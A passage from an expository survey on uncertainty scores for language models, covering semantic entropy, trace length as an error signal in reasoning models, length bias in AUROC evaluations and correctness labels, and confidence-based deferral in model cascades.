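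A small sample can also miss a minority answer. If a model outputs London one time in ten and Paris otherwise, there is a 35% chance that all ten samples will be Paris, which gives an entropy of zero. More samples make a miss less likely, but each one requires another generation, which matters if the score is meant to save calls to a larger model. *Semantic Uncertainty* found no significant improvement beyond ten samples. In the tests by Seifi and colleagues, going from five to ten samples raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.73 on short answers and from 0.69 to 0.72 on long ones.

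Sampling more answers does not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutation of the KRAS protein and sometimes a similar wrong one. If the wrong mutation had appeared consistently in its training data, every sample could repeat the error, and the entropy would then be zero.

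Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the most dangerous AI failures are confident and systematic. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maths question on which a small Qwen model's sampled answers agreed on a wrong result. The model's internal state still contained a sign of uncertainty, but a score based only on the meaning of the answers could not detect it.

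### Short and long answers compared

In September 2026, Seifi and colleagues published a comparison of uncertainty scores at different answer lengths. They tested twelve open models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL series, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on three groups of questions. The short group combined the two multiple-choice sets with questions that had short free-form answers, the sentence group had 200 questions that required a full sentence, and the long group had open-ended questions. The models wrote their answers at a temperature of 0.1, and the researchers computed token entropies from a second output at temperature 1. Compute is measured in model runs, including the one that produces the answer.

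| Score | Cost | AUROC, short | AUROC, sentence | AUROC, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 2 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Maximum token entropy | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Kernel language entropy measures degrees of similarity between answers instead of sorting them into separate groups. For each pair of answers, it counts whether entailment holds in both directions, one or neither, so "1 October 1998" and "1998" would count as partly alike because only the first entails the second. P(true) is the probability that the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true or false.

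On short answers, maximum token entropy slightly outperformed semantic entropy with less than a fifth of the compute. Kernel language entropy was marginally better than both, so the token score's main advantage there was that it needed less compute. The token score's performance also depends on using the second output. When Seifi and colleagues took the maximum from the original answer at temperature 0.1, AUROC on short answers was only 0.62, because a low temperature pushes most token entropies close to zero.

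On long answers, the two token scores were close to guessing, while the sampling-based scores kept most of their accuracy. The mean may have been weak because of dilution, and the maximum because a long answer has many chances of a harmless spike. Seifi and colleagues suggest that correctness depends much less on any single token when the answer is long. The groups also differ in task, so the comparison doesn't isolate length, and the long group has only 278 questions. A language model judged each response as a whole, so a single false claim could make a long answer count as wrong.

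Semantic entropy doesn't always have the advantage on long outputs. On the two reasoning datasets of Lau and colleagues, normalised semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.719 and 0.659, while length-normalised predictive entropy, which doesn't group answers by meaning, had 0.702 and 0.665. Larger models can also do without sampling. Seifi and colleagues found that, among models with 26 billion parameters or more, P(true) reached 0.76 on long answers, compared with 0.72 for kernel language entropy.

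They then built a system that selects the score by answer length, with a separate threshold for each length range. It uses maximum token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. Its AUROC over all the benchmarks was 0.74, the same as for kernel language entropy, and it used 2 units of computation instead of 11. A version that also asked the model to reply "UNKNOWN" when unsure, and flagged every question that got this reply, raised AUROC to 0.79 with 3 units. With selective risk capped at 20%, however, this system could answer only 36% of the questions in the long group, whereas a perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 70%.

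## Reasoning traces: when length itself predicts error

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. The trace can run to thousands of tokens even when the answer is a single number, so it dominates any score computed over the whole output. Its length can also help predict whether the answer is wrong, so it is risky to treat every link between length and uncertainty as a bias.

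### Why wrong answers tend to follow long traces

Harder problems take more steps, any of which can go wrong. Failed attempts also lengthen the trace. A model can stop if its first solution passes a check, but it will often try another method if that solution fails. If no method works and the model guesses, the trace is long and the answer is probably wrong.

Suppose a model answers half its questions after one attempt of 400 tokens and gets 90% of them right. It needs three attempts and 1,200 tokens for the other half and gets 60% right. Trace length then has an AUROC of 0.70 for predicting errors. Deferring every long trace lowers the error rate from 25% to 10% on the remaining questions, but it also defers six correct answers for every four wrong ones.

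### Trace length as an uncertainty score

Real models give similar figures. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested six reasoning models, all derived from Qwen2.5. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, which ranged from trivia to medical exams. Three prompts asked for the model's confidence in different forms: a phrase such as "highly likely", a number from 0 to 100, or a number given after listing five guesses. The AUROC of trace length, averaged over the datasets, was:

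| Model | Phrase | Number | Five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.631 |
| iw-SFT-32B | 0.756 | 0.738 | 0.703 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 0.743 | 0.738 | 0.754 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.714 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 0.679 | 0.685 | 0.651 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.557 | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| Nemotron-7B | 0.688 | 0.695 | 0.625 |
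| OpenThinker3-7B | 0.646 | 0.625 | 0.596 |

Trace length was a better signal in every reasoning model than in the ordinary model of the same size. The cleanest comparisons involve iw-SFT and the two OpenThinker models, which started from the ordinary models in the table. The other three started from versions of Qwen2.5 without instruction training, so reasoning training is not the only difference between them and the ordinary models.

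Results varied more between datasets than between models. Among the 32B reasoning models, AUROC ranged from 0.554 for R1-Distill on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, to 0.851 for OpenThinker2 on TriviaQA. Length generally predicted errors less well on datasets where the models were less accurate.

The 32B reasoning models' stated confidence did about as well as length, with averages from 0.661 to 0.760. Devic and colleagues put the two scores on a common scale and added them. The sum did better than each score alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, so length and stated confidence must carry partly different information. Length has the practical advantage of needing neither token probabilities nor a special prompt, if the operator can see the trace.

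Much of the signal seems to come from words such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "Alternatively". Devic and colleagues call these forking tokens because they tend to appear where token entropy is high and the text could go in several directions. For each dataset, they counted how often the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy appeared in a trace. With OpenThinker2, this count had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for trace length and 0.744 for the summed log-probabilities of the entire trace. With Skywork-OR1, the figures were 0.699, 0.693 and 0.711. For both models, the summed score improved on trace length by less than 0.02.

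### Is it only difficulty, or a side effect of training?

To test whether length predicts errors only because harder questions produce both longer traces and more errors, Devic and colleagues gave OpenThinker2-32B 10,000 mathematics questions that a language model had rated for difficulty. Correct traces grew longer as rated difficulty rose, but length still predicted errors better than chance within each difficulty band. Difficulty may still explain part of this result, because the ratings are coarse and a question in the middle band may be unusually hard for this model.

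Training could also create the link directly. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, gives each response a positive or negative advantage depending on how its reward compares with that of other responses to the same question. It then divides the advantage by the response's length. An advantage of −1 penalises a wrong response by 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but by only 0.001 per token if it has 1,000. The method therefore favours long wrong responses over short wrong ones, and short correct responses over long correct ones.

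A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with both methods on competition mathematics. The average AUROC of trace length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so the signal does not depend on the division. But both gains are small and came mostly from a few datasets. With Dr. GRPO, AUROC rose from 0.538 to 0.683 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.667 to 0.628 on Folktexts, where the model predicts people's incomes from census data.

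The division did affect response lengths. On TriviaQA, wrong responses averaged 2,846 characters after GRPO and correct ones 795. After Dr. GRPO, the averages were 1,314 and 1,003. AUROC was still slightly lower with GRPO (0.643 against 0.683), because it depends only on the order of the lengths, and a few very long wrong responses can raise the average without changing the order much.

These experiments provide little evidence about where the stronger signal in the 32B models came from. Three of the four were trained to imitate traces from DeepSeek-R1, and the fourth, Skywork-OR1, was built on one of those three. All four may have acquired the link between length and error from R1's own traces.

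### Summed scores on long solutions

When longer responses are more likely to be wrong, a score summed over tokens benefits from that pattern even if it wasn't designed to. In *TokUR*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) make small random changes to a model's attention weights, average the resulting token probabilities, and sum the token entropies over the whole response. They justify summing on the grounds that the expected total, over all the responses a model might give, equals its predictive entropy, but predictive entropy also has a length bias.

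Zhang and colleagues tested the score on ordinary instruction-trained models that write out their solutions. One of their comparisons is DeepConf, which averages a measure of token confidence. The AUROCs were:

| Model and questions | TokUR (summed) | DeepConf (averaged) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.751 | 0.757 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, competition mathematics (MATH500) | 0.806 | 0.718 |
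| Llama 3.2 1B, harder mathematics (DeepScaleR) | 0.836 | 0.717 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.810 | 0.833 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition mathematics (MATH500) | 0.825 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harder mathematics (DeepScaleR) | 0.853 | 0.731 |

The summed score did much better than the averaged one on the two harder sets and slightly worse on school arithmetic. Length could explain part of this, since solutions to hard problems probably vary more in length. But the two scores also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of summing rather than averaging.

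### Filler that adds length and nothing else

Braun, Loose and colleagues (*U-Space*, October 2026) varied the length of the reasoning trace while holding the question and answer fixed. They asked the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 to answer 24 short factual questions, such as "What color is snow?", and recorded its answers with an empty trace. They then filled the trace with counting ("1, 2, 3, 4" and so on), followed by the same answer, and recomputed the scores at 100 different lengths, up to 20,000 tokens. At each length, they confirmed that the model would still choose the original answer if it always took the most likely token.

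The scores responded in three ways:

| Response to more filler | Scores |
|---|---|
| Grew | Summed score, TokUR |
| Drifted towards the filler's value | Averaged score, mean token entropy, DeepConf, Self-Certainty |
| Stayed nearly constant, or changed modestly and then levelled off | Probability of the first token, a reading of the model's internal state at the end of the trace |

Self-Certainty is also an average, and measures how far each token distribution is from uniform. Braun and colleagues' own measure compares the internal state at the end-of-trace marker with directions associated with words of doubt and certainty. Because they take it at a single point, additional tokens do not enter it directly.

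If a reasoning trace contains 20,000 filler tokens at 0.01 nats each and a one-token answer at 0.5 nats, its total entropy is 200.5 nats and its average is about 0.01 nats per token. The total would make the answer look very uncertain and the average would make it look almost certain, although the answer token's entropy is still 0.5 nats.

The experiment shows that length alone can change these scores, but not how much it changes them in practice. Counting is extremely predictable, whereas a real trace gets longer partly because the model is trying other approaches. The model's confidence can also change while the answer is held fixed, since an answer can remain the most likely one even as its probability falls. Braun and colleagues left out semantic entropy because it would have required sampling new answers.

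### Comparing traces of similar length

The same researchers also measured how much the scores depend on length in real traces. They used Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 (27B) and Magistral Small 1.1, with 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks covering general knowledge, olympiad mathematics, graduate-level subjects and trivia. Wrong traces were longer on all four, with medians from 1.33 to 4.79 times those of correct traces. Braun and colleagues computed AUROC over all the responses and again among responses of similar length, a method called length matching:

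| Score | Gemma 4, all | Gemma 4, matched | Qwen3.5, all | Qwen3.5, matched | Magistral, all | Magistral, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.701 | 0.521 | 0.677 | 0.527 | 0.678 | 0.523 |
| TokUR | 0.751 | 0.651 | 0.683 | 0.613 | 0.655 | 0.542 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.683 | 0.661 | 0.728 | 0.689 | 0.608 | 0.626 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.694 | 0.686 | 0.658 | 0.635 |
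| U-Lens | 0.732 | 0.684 | 0.743 | 0.710 | 0.657 | 0.683 |

Trace length alone predicted errors better than mean token entropy on Gemma 4 and Magistral. It also outperformed semantic entropy on both models, without the ten extra sampled answers that semantic entropy used. These results extend Devic and colleagues' finding beyond the Qwen family.

When the comparison was restricted to traces of similar length, TokUR lost the most of the uncertainty scores, from 0.07 on Qwen3.5 to 0.11 on Magistral, where it ended up little better than guessing. Much of its ranking ability on these models therefore came from length. Mean token entropy lost far less, and on Magistral it improved from 0.608 to 0.626. Dilution may explain the improvement. Wrong traces tend to be long, and if long traces also have low average entropy, differences in length would make wrong traces look less uncertain. Comparing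 traces of similar length would reduce this effect.

Braun and colleagues' full score, U-Lens, multiplies their reading of the internal state by the trace's mean token entropy. It had the highest matched AUROC on all three models. But the filler test covered only the internal reading, and mean token entropy would still change with added filler. On Magistral, multiplying by mean token entropy lowered the unmatched AUROC from 0.685 to 0.657.

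Matched results measure what a score adds beyond length, not how well it would work in use. On Gemma 4, TokUR had the highest AUROC over all responses, though much of its advantage comes from length. If future traces resembled these, it would still be a good choice for an operator who could run its five passes.

### The shape of the fall in entropy

Two traces of the same length and mean entropy can still differ in how their entropy changes along the way. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, May 2026) followed uncertainty through traces from five small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen 3 0.6B. The last two are reasoning models. The tasks were GSM8K and ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles.

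They summarised each trace by its average uncertainty near the start, middle and end, the slope of a straight line fitted to the uncertainty, and how well that line fits. They did this for token entropy and several related measures, then trained a classifier to predict from these features whether the final answer was correct. On GSM8K, the AUROC of a logistic regression ranged from 0.727 for Qwen 3 to 0.807 for Qwen 2.5. On ProntoQA, it ranged from 0.519 for Qwen 2.5, which is close to chance, to 0.799 for Llama 3.1.

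In the averages plotted for Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, entropy fell along both correct and incorrect traces. For all five models, incorrect traces usually had higher uncertainty throughout, and their uncertainty usually fell less than that of correct traces. Grünefeld and colleagues contradict themselves on this last point. Their discussion links a steeper fall to wrong answers, but their model-by-model analysis and abstract link it to correct ones.

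In Llama 3.1, the fall was closer to a straight line in correct traces than in incorrect ones, while in the reasoning models the opposite was true. A rule that treated an irregular fall as a sign of error would therefore work for Llama 3.1 but would tend to flag correct traces in Qwen 3.

The slope may itself reflect trace length, because the same total fall in entropy gives a shallower slope over a longer trace. For example, a fall of 0.3 nats gives a slope of −0.001 per token over 300 tokens and −0.0001 over 3,000. The main comparison was with Self-Certainty, so it is unclear how much of the classifier's success a plain token count could have matched.

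Errors may be detectable before a trace ends. With only the first 300 tokens, the best AUROC on GSM8K was already 0.801. But for models that write short solutions, 300 tokens may cover most of the trace.

In one example, Qwen 3 was asked how much more likely a dice result with a probability of 50% was than one with a probability of 25%. In one version of the question, it chose the ratio and answered 200% instead of 25%, the difference. Its uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the surrounding average where it chose the ratio, which a classifier might detect. But the largest peaks in both the correct and the incorrect trace were at the opening and at the "Final Answer" heading, so a detector that looked only for the highest peak would have missed the mistake.

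### A new prompt, budget or training method

The link between length and error can change even when the model stays the same. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on NonambigQA, a set of short factual questions, Devic and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.422 for trace length when the prompt asked for a confidence phrase and 0.647 when it asked for five guesses. Longer outputs were therefore more likely to be correct under the first prompt and less likely to be correct under the second. On Folktexts, the same change of prompt lowered AUROC from 0.642 to 0.428.

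Reasoning models were steadier, but the prompt still affected them. Asking for five guesses instead of a phrase lowered Nemotron-7B's AUROC from 0.757 to 0.595 on SciQ, a set of science questions, possibly because listing guesses adds text whether or not the model is unsure. Removing the request for confidence changed the 32B reasoning models' averages by at most 0.005 compared with the numerical prompt.

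A token budget can also create part of the correlation. The main tests of trace length had a limit of 4,096 tokens. A trace that reaches the limit before giving an answer is among the longest, and if evaluators count it as wrong, the limit adds to the correlation between length and error. The limit can't explain the whole correlation, because Braun and colleagues allowed at least 32,768 tokens, excluded unfinished responses and still found AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.70 for length.

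In one set of tests, Devic and colleagues doubled the token limit to 8,192 and raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, with a prompt that asked only for an answer. The average AUROC of trace length hardly changed for OpenThinker2 (0.735 to 0.728) but fell from 0.720 to 0.693 for Skywork-OR1. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Skywork-OR1's AUROC fell from 0.803 to 0.727. Because the token limit and temperature changed together, the higher limit may not be responsible for these drops.

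Training a model to keep its traces short or to a set length would probably weaken the signal too. If every trace stopped at 1,000 tokens, length would have an AUROC of 0.5 regardless of how often the model was wrong. This is an inference, because Devic and colleagues deliberately studied models whose training did not control length.

Even when length still helps rank a model's responses by how likely they are to be wrong, a threshold chosen for one model may not work for another. On TriviaQA, wrong responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 886 characters, while correct ones from Skywork-OR1 averaged 2,666, although the two models were about equally accurate. A cutoff of 2,000 characters would probably accept most of Qwen's mistakes and withhold many of Skywork's correct answers.

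## How to test whether a score measures more than length

AUROC depends on the correctness labels as well as the uncertainty score. If the correctness function is biased toward marking long answers wrong and the score tends to be high for long answers, this shared bias raises AUROC even when the score has not detected any errors.

### How labels can reward length bias

ROUGE-L, a common correctness function, measures how many words an answer and a reference answer share in the same order. Its F1 version combines recall, the share of the reference found in the answer, with precision, the share of the answer that matches the reference. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model's answer has $n$ words, one of which is "Paris". Recall is 1 and precision is $1/n$, so

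$$F_1 = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

With a threshold of 0.3, a five-word answer counts as correct (0.33), but a six-word answer such as "The capital of France is Paris" counts as wrong (0.29).

Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each are right. A score that rates every long answer as more uncertain than every short one has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the correctness function marks half of the correct long answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes, the measured AUROC is 0.63. If it marks all of them as wrong, the measured AUROC is 0.83. The opposite score, which rates every short answer as more uncertain, would get 0.37 and 0.17 with the same labels, although its true AUROC is also 0.5.

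### Independent errors and shared bias

Label errors don't always favour one score over another. Santilli and colleagues analyse the case where the errors are independent of the uncertainty score, given whether each answer is actually correct. Let $r$ be the share of answers labelled correct that are actually correct, and $s$ the share labelled wrong that are actually wrong. AUROC compares pairs of answers, one labelled correct and one labelled wrong.

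Both labels are right with probability $rs$, and the score then orders the pair properly as often as its true AUROC, $A$. Both labels are wrong with probability $(1-r)(1-s)$, which reverses the pair and gives $1-A$. If only one label is wrong, the two answers are really both correct or both wrong, so the order is a coin toss. Adding these cases and simplifying gives the measured AUROC:

$$\hat A = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(r + s - 1)$$

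With $r = s = 0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. The paper's main text calls AUROC "unbiased" in this case, but the derivation in its appendix shows that independent errors pull it towards 0.5. As long as $r + s$ is greater than 1, the ranking of scores stays the same, apart from chance variation, but the gaps between their AUROCs shrink, so an evaluator needs more data to tell them apart.

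A bias shared by the correctness function and the uncertainty score affects how the score orders pairs in which one label is wrong. Suppose the correctness function rejects a correct long answer and accepts a correct short one. A score that rises with length will give the long answer the higher uncertainty more than half the time, which matches the labels. Its AUROC is then too high, while the AUROC of a score that falls with length is too low. This can change how the scores rank against each other, and collecting more data labeled the same way will not fix it. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could also create a shared bias, by both raising a model's uncertainty and reducing an answer's overlap with the reference.

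### Length under different correctness functions

To see how much this matters, Santilli and colleagues combined four question-answering datasets, four models of about 7 billion parameters, eight uncertainty scores and seven correctness functions. They asked the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence. Four people also judged whether each of 450 answers from one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, matched the reference.

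Length alone was competitive with the uncertainty scores when the correctness labels came from word overlap or text-embedding similarity, but it ranked last when they came from a language model acting as judge. Labels from the ROUGE F1 measures had rank correlations of −0.5 to −0.7 with length, so longer answers were more likely to be labeled wrong. The correlation was about zero for the model judge and −0.1 for AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check factual consistency.

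The human judgements suggest that the model judge was closer to the truth than ROUGE-L. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80 to 0.85 between the judge and each annotator, about the same as between annotators (0.83 to 0.86). For ROUGE-L F1, kappa was about 0.46 with a threshold of 0.1 and zero with a threshold of 0.5, which several earlier papers had used. The 0.5 threshold may have worked better in those papers if their models' answers were about as short as the references.

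Santilli and colleagues also report how each uncertainty score correlates with length, but do not state whether higher values mean confidence or uncertainty. The correlation they give for sequence probability is −0.9. Uncertainty based on sequence probability must rise with length, so the values appear to measure confidence. With the signs reversed, the correlations between uncertainty and length are:

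| Score | Rank correlation with length |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability (ranks as the summed score does) | +0.9 |
| Detector trained on ROUGE-L labels | +0.7 |
| Entropy over sampled answers | +0.4 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | +0.3 |
| Detector trained on model-judge labels | 0.0 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.1 |
| Semantic entropy, not normalised | −0.1 |
| Perplexity (ranks as the averaged score does) | −0.3 |

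Length-normalised semantic entropy was more closely related to length than the raw version, possibly because longer answers split into more groups. The two trained detectors differ only in their labels, which suggests that a detector can learn length bias from a biased correctness function. Testing the detector on the same kind of labels would then hide that bias.

Recall avoids the length penalty, because extra words don't reduce the share of the reference that an answer contains. But it would mark "Paris, Lyon or Marseille" correct when the question asks for the capital of France. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend model judges, checked against human labels on each new task. They also warn against using the same model as the judge and as part of the uncertainty score, because both could then be wrong on the same answers.

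### Errors of automated judges

Few researchers check automated labels against human judgements. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, published between 2020 and March 2026. Of the 61 that used automated labels, only 14 made this comparison. Model judges were the most common source of labels, but 19 papers used word overlap.

Ilia and Aziz then collected human labels for four small models' answers to 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of which were ambiguous. They used these labels to rank seven uncertainty scores by AUROC, and repeated the ranking with labels from a range of automated judges. They grouped the judges by their F1 against the human labels.

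With judges whose F1 was above 0.7, the score that ranked first under the human labels had an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3 in all 12 combinations of model and question set. With judges whose F1 was below 0.3, its average rank fell to between 4.4 and 6.4 in nine of the 12. Poor judges also inflated weak scores. For Qwen 7B on TriviaQA, they raised the AUROC of predictive entropy from 0.67 to an average of 0.96, which moved it from last place to an average rank of 1.3.

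In the other three combinations, the best score was a summed or averaged log-probability, and it stayed near the top even with poor judges such as exact matching and strict overlap measures. A conventionally worded answer is probably both more likely under the model and more likely to match the reference, which would favour scores based on probability. Ilia and Aziz did not test this explanation or isolate the effect of length.

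Good judges also understated the AUROC of the best scores. For Llama 8B on TriviaQA, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels and about 0.81 with good judges. Independent errors would cause some of this loss, because they reduce every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same proportion. With $r = s = 0.9$, an AUROC of 0.92 falls by 0.08 and one of 0.69 falls by 0.04. But independent errors would not systematically change the ranking, so the large changes in rank suggest that the poor judges' errors were related to the scores.

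Even judges with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9 differed in how closely they reproduced the ranking of uncertainty scores under human labels. F1 does not show whether a judge's mistakes fall on answers with high or low confidence. Marking a correct answer wrong makes a good uncertainty score look worse if the answer had high confidence and better if it had low confidence. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend labelling a small sample by hand and checking whether the judge ranks the uncertainty scores as the human labels do, even if the judge was used in earlier work. ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 was among their good judges for Llama 8B on TriviaQA, although it had agreed poorly with human labels on Santilli and colleagues' full-sentence answers.

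### Length and position as baselines

Once the labels are sound, the simplest test is to use the number of tokens as an uncertainty score and compute its AUROC. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* proposes this baseline because a model that doesn't know an answer may write more, with less content. In Braun and colleagues' tests of reasoning models, length had an average AUROC of 0.686, higher than nine of the twelve uncertainty scores they compared it with.

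A strong length baseline does not prove that the labels are sound. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) defends its own length baseline against Santilli and colleagues' objection, but acknowledges that its grader marks a response wrong if it can't match the response to one of the offered options, and that such responses are systematically longer, especially for Gemma models. Braun and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out responses they could not parse, but this ignores a real kind of failure.

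Length also transferred worst of the several signals that *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* fitted on one benchmark and applied to others. Its performance fell in all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. An uncertainty score that only matches length on one benchmark could therefore be the better choice if it keeps its performance on new questions.

A regression can test whether an uncertainty score and length detect the same errors, which comparing their AUROCs does not reveal. The evaluator first predicts correctness from length alone, then adds the score and measures how much AUROC improves. *UMAS* (2026), which proposes a score for systems of several language models working together, uses a stricter version in which the starting model already includes the summed log-probability, the length of the final output and the length of the whole exchange. Adding the UMAS score raised AUROC by 0.04 on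 average, and the gain was significant in 14 of 20 settings. However, a simple logistic regression can only represent an effect of length that goes in one direction. If very short and very long answers were both often wrong, a score could appear to add information just by capturing that pattern.

For scores attached to single words or claims, the matching baseline is position. To learn whether a score relies on position, an evaluator has to move the item or compare items at similar positions, because comparing the score with the baseline isn't enough. Token entropy lost to the baseline on all six models in the image caption tests described earlier, yet editing the captions showed that entropy did not rely on position. A detector that beats the baseline could still be combining position with other information. Question difficulty can also serve as a baseline, which matters most when a small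 model defers to a larger one.

### Comparing outputs of similar length

An evaluator can remove most of the differences in length by sorting the outputs by length, dividing them into bands, computing AUROC within each band and averaging the results. Braun and colleagues credit this approach partly to Li, Liu and Zhang, who recomputed uncertainty metrics within bands of word count in their 2026 work on diffusion language models. Braun and colleagues used ten bands for each model, benchmark and run, and weighted the average by band size.

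The order of the scores can change. These are averages over their three reasoning models:

| Score | AUROC, all outputs | AUROC, within bands |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Feature-Gaps | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.677 | 0.626 |
| Averaged score | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| SentenceSAR | 0.637 | 0.579 |

Feature-Gaps, a detector trained on labelled examples, did better than the averaged score when all outputs were compared together, but worse within length bands. SentenceSAR, which samples ten answers and weights them by similarity, had an even larger drop in performance within bands.

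Length still had an AUROC slightly above 0.5 within these bands, because outputs in the same band can differ in length. *UMAS* used only four bands, and length kept an AUROC of 0.560, down from 0.663. Reporting length's AUROC within bands shows how much of its effect remains. Narrower bands would remove more of the effect but leave fewer errors in each band. With 1,000 questions and ten bands, there are at most 100 outputs per band, and the bands of short traces may contain only a few wrong answers.

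A score can do well within each length band and still treat short and long outputs unfairly when a single threshold is applied to both. Suppose correct short answers score 0.2 and wrong ones 0.4, while correct long answers score 0.6 and wrong ones 0.8. AUROC is 1 within each band, but any threshold that accepts the correct long answers also accepts the wrong short ones. To detect this, an evaluator has to compare the error rates of short and long answers with similar scores.

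Comparing traces only within length bands also discards useful information about length. In the earlier example of a model that solved easy questions in 400 tokens and hard ones in 1,200, length had an AUROC of 0.70 over all traces. Within each band its AUROC would be 0.5, even though long traces were wrong more often. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that one model's hallucination rate was 0.27 in the shortest fifth of responses and 0.85 in the longest fifth, on the only dataset in the paper with widely varying response lengths. An operator would want to use that difference. The paper found no consistent dependence on length across the uncertainty scores it tested, and concluded that length alone did not explain the performance of all of them.

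For a tighter comparison, the evaluator can pair each wrong answer with a correct one of nearly the same length and count how often the wrong one has the higher uncertainty score. If both answers come from the same question, the comparison also controls for difficulty. But many answers may have no match. In the longest fifth of responses just described, there were 15 correct responses for every 85 wrong ones, so one-to-one matching would discard at least 70 of those 85 failures. The result would provide little evidence about the responses most in need of review.

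A benchmark can instead balance length from the start. In *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined responses to IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. Wrong responses were generally longer, but not for every type of instruction, so matching on length across the whole set could leave imbalances within a type. Their Controlled version of the benchmark balances the lengths of correct and incorrect responses. Such a set is good for comparing scores, but an operator can't use it to predict coverage or selective risk because it no longer has the mix of lengths that a system would encounter in use.

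### Changing the length directly

In all these comparisons, whatever caused the differences in length may also affect correctness. Controlled lengthening avoids this problem by changing the length while keeping the answer fixed, as Braun and colleagues did when they filled reasoning traces with counting. But filler may affect a score differently from real reasoning.

Tasks with only one acceptable long answer are a more natural setting and need no judge. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* introduces SALT, a benchmark of six such tasks, and tests more than 50 models. Because a program generates the tasks, it can check every small unit of an answer. Confidence scores mostly failed to rank these units by correctness, but they separated correct lines from incorrect ones more clearly.

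SALT also lets researchers alter an answer at chosen points during generation, which separates the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of the length already generated. Earlier mistakes caused further errors, and length itself also reduced accuracy, but only up to a limit. So on these tasks, some of the link between length and uncertainty is informative even when the earlier text is correct. The tasks don't test how scores handle harmless differences in wording, because each has only one correct text.

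## Deferring from a small model to a larger one

A cascade runs a small, cheap model on every question and passes some questions on to a larger model. Length bias changes which questions the larger model gets. If an uncertainty score is too high for long answers, the operator pays for the larger model to redo good long answers, while bad short ones go to the user.

### Chow's rule and the best possible rule

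The small model answers first, and a deferral rule computes a confidence $s(x)$ from that answer. The system keeps the answer if $s(x)$ is at least a threshold $t$ and otherwise sends the question to the large model. A higher $t$ means more calls to the large model.

For a classifier, Chow's rule uses the probability of the chosen label as the confidence. If a small spam filter gives "spam" a probability of 0.62 and the threshold is 0.7, the filter passes the message to the large model.

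This rule ignores how well the large model would do. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best possible rule, which defers when

$$P(\text{large model right} \mid x) - P(\text{small model right} \mid x) > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of a call to the large model, expressed as a loss of accuracy. Suppose the small model has a 30% chance of being right on one question and 60% on another, and the large model has 35% and 95%. Even with perfect estimates of the small model's chances, Chow's rule defers the 30% question first and gains 5 percentage points. Deferring the other would have gained 35.

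The small model's confidence is enough for deciding when to defer if it ranks questions in the same order as the difference between the two models' chances of being right. This holds, for example, when the large model has the same chance of being right on every question. It can fail when the large model is a specialist that does well on only some of the questions, or when some questions have labels so unreliable that neither model can do better than chance on those questions.

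### Three versions for text

Gupta and colleagues extend Chow's rule to generated text in three ways. For an output whose tokens have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_L$, the confidence is

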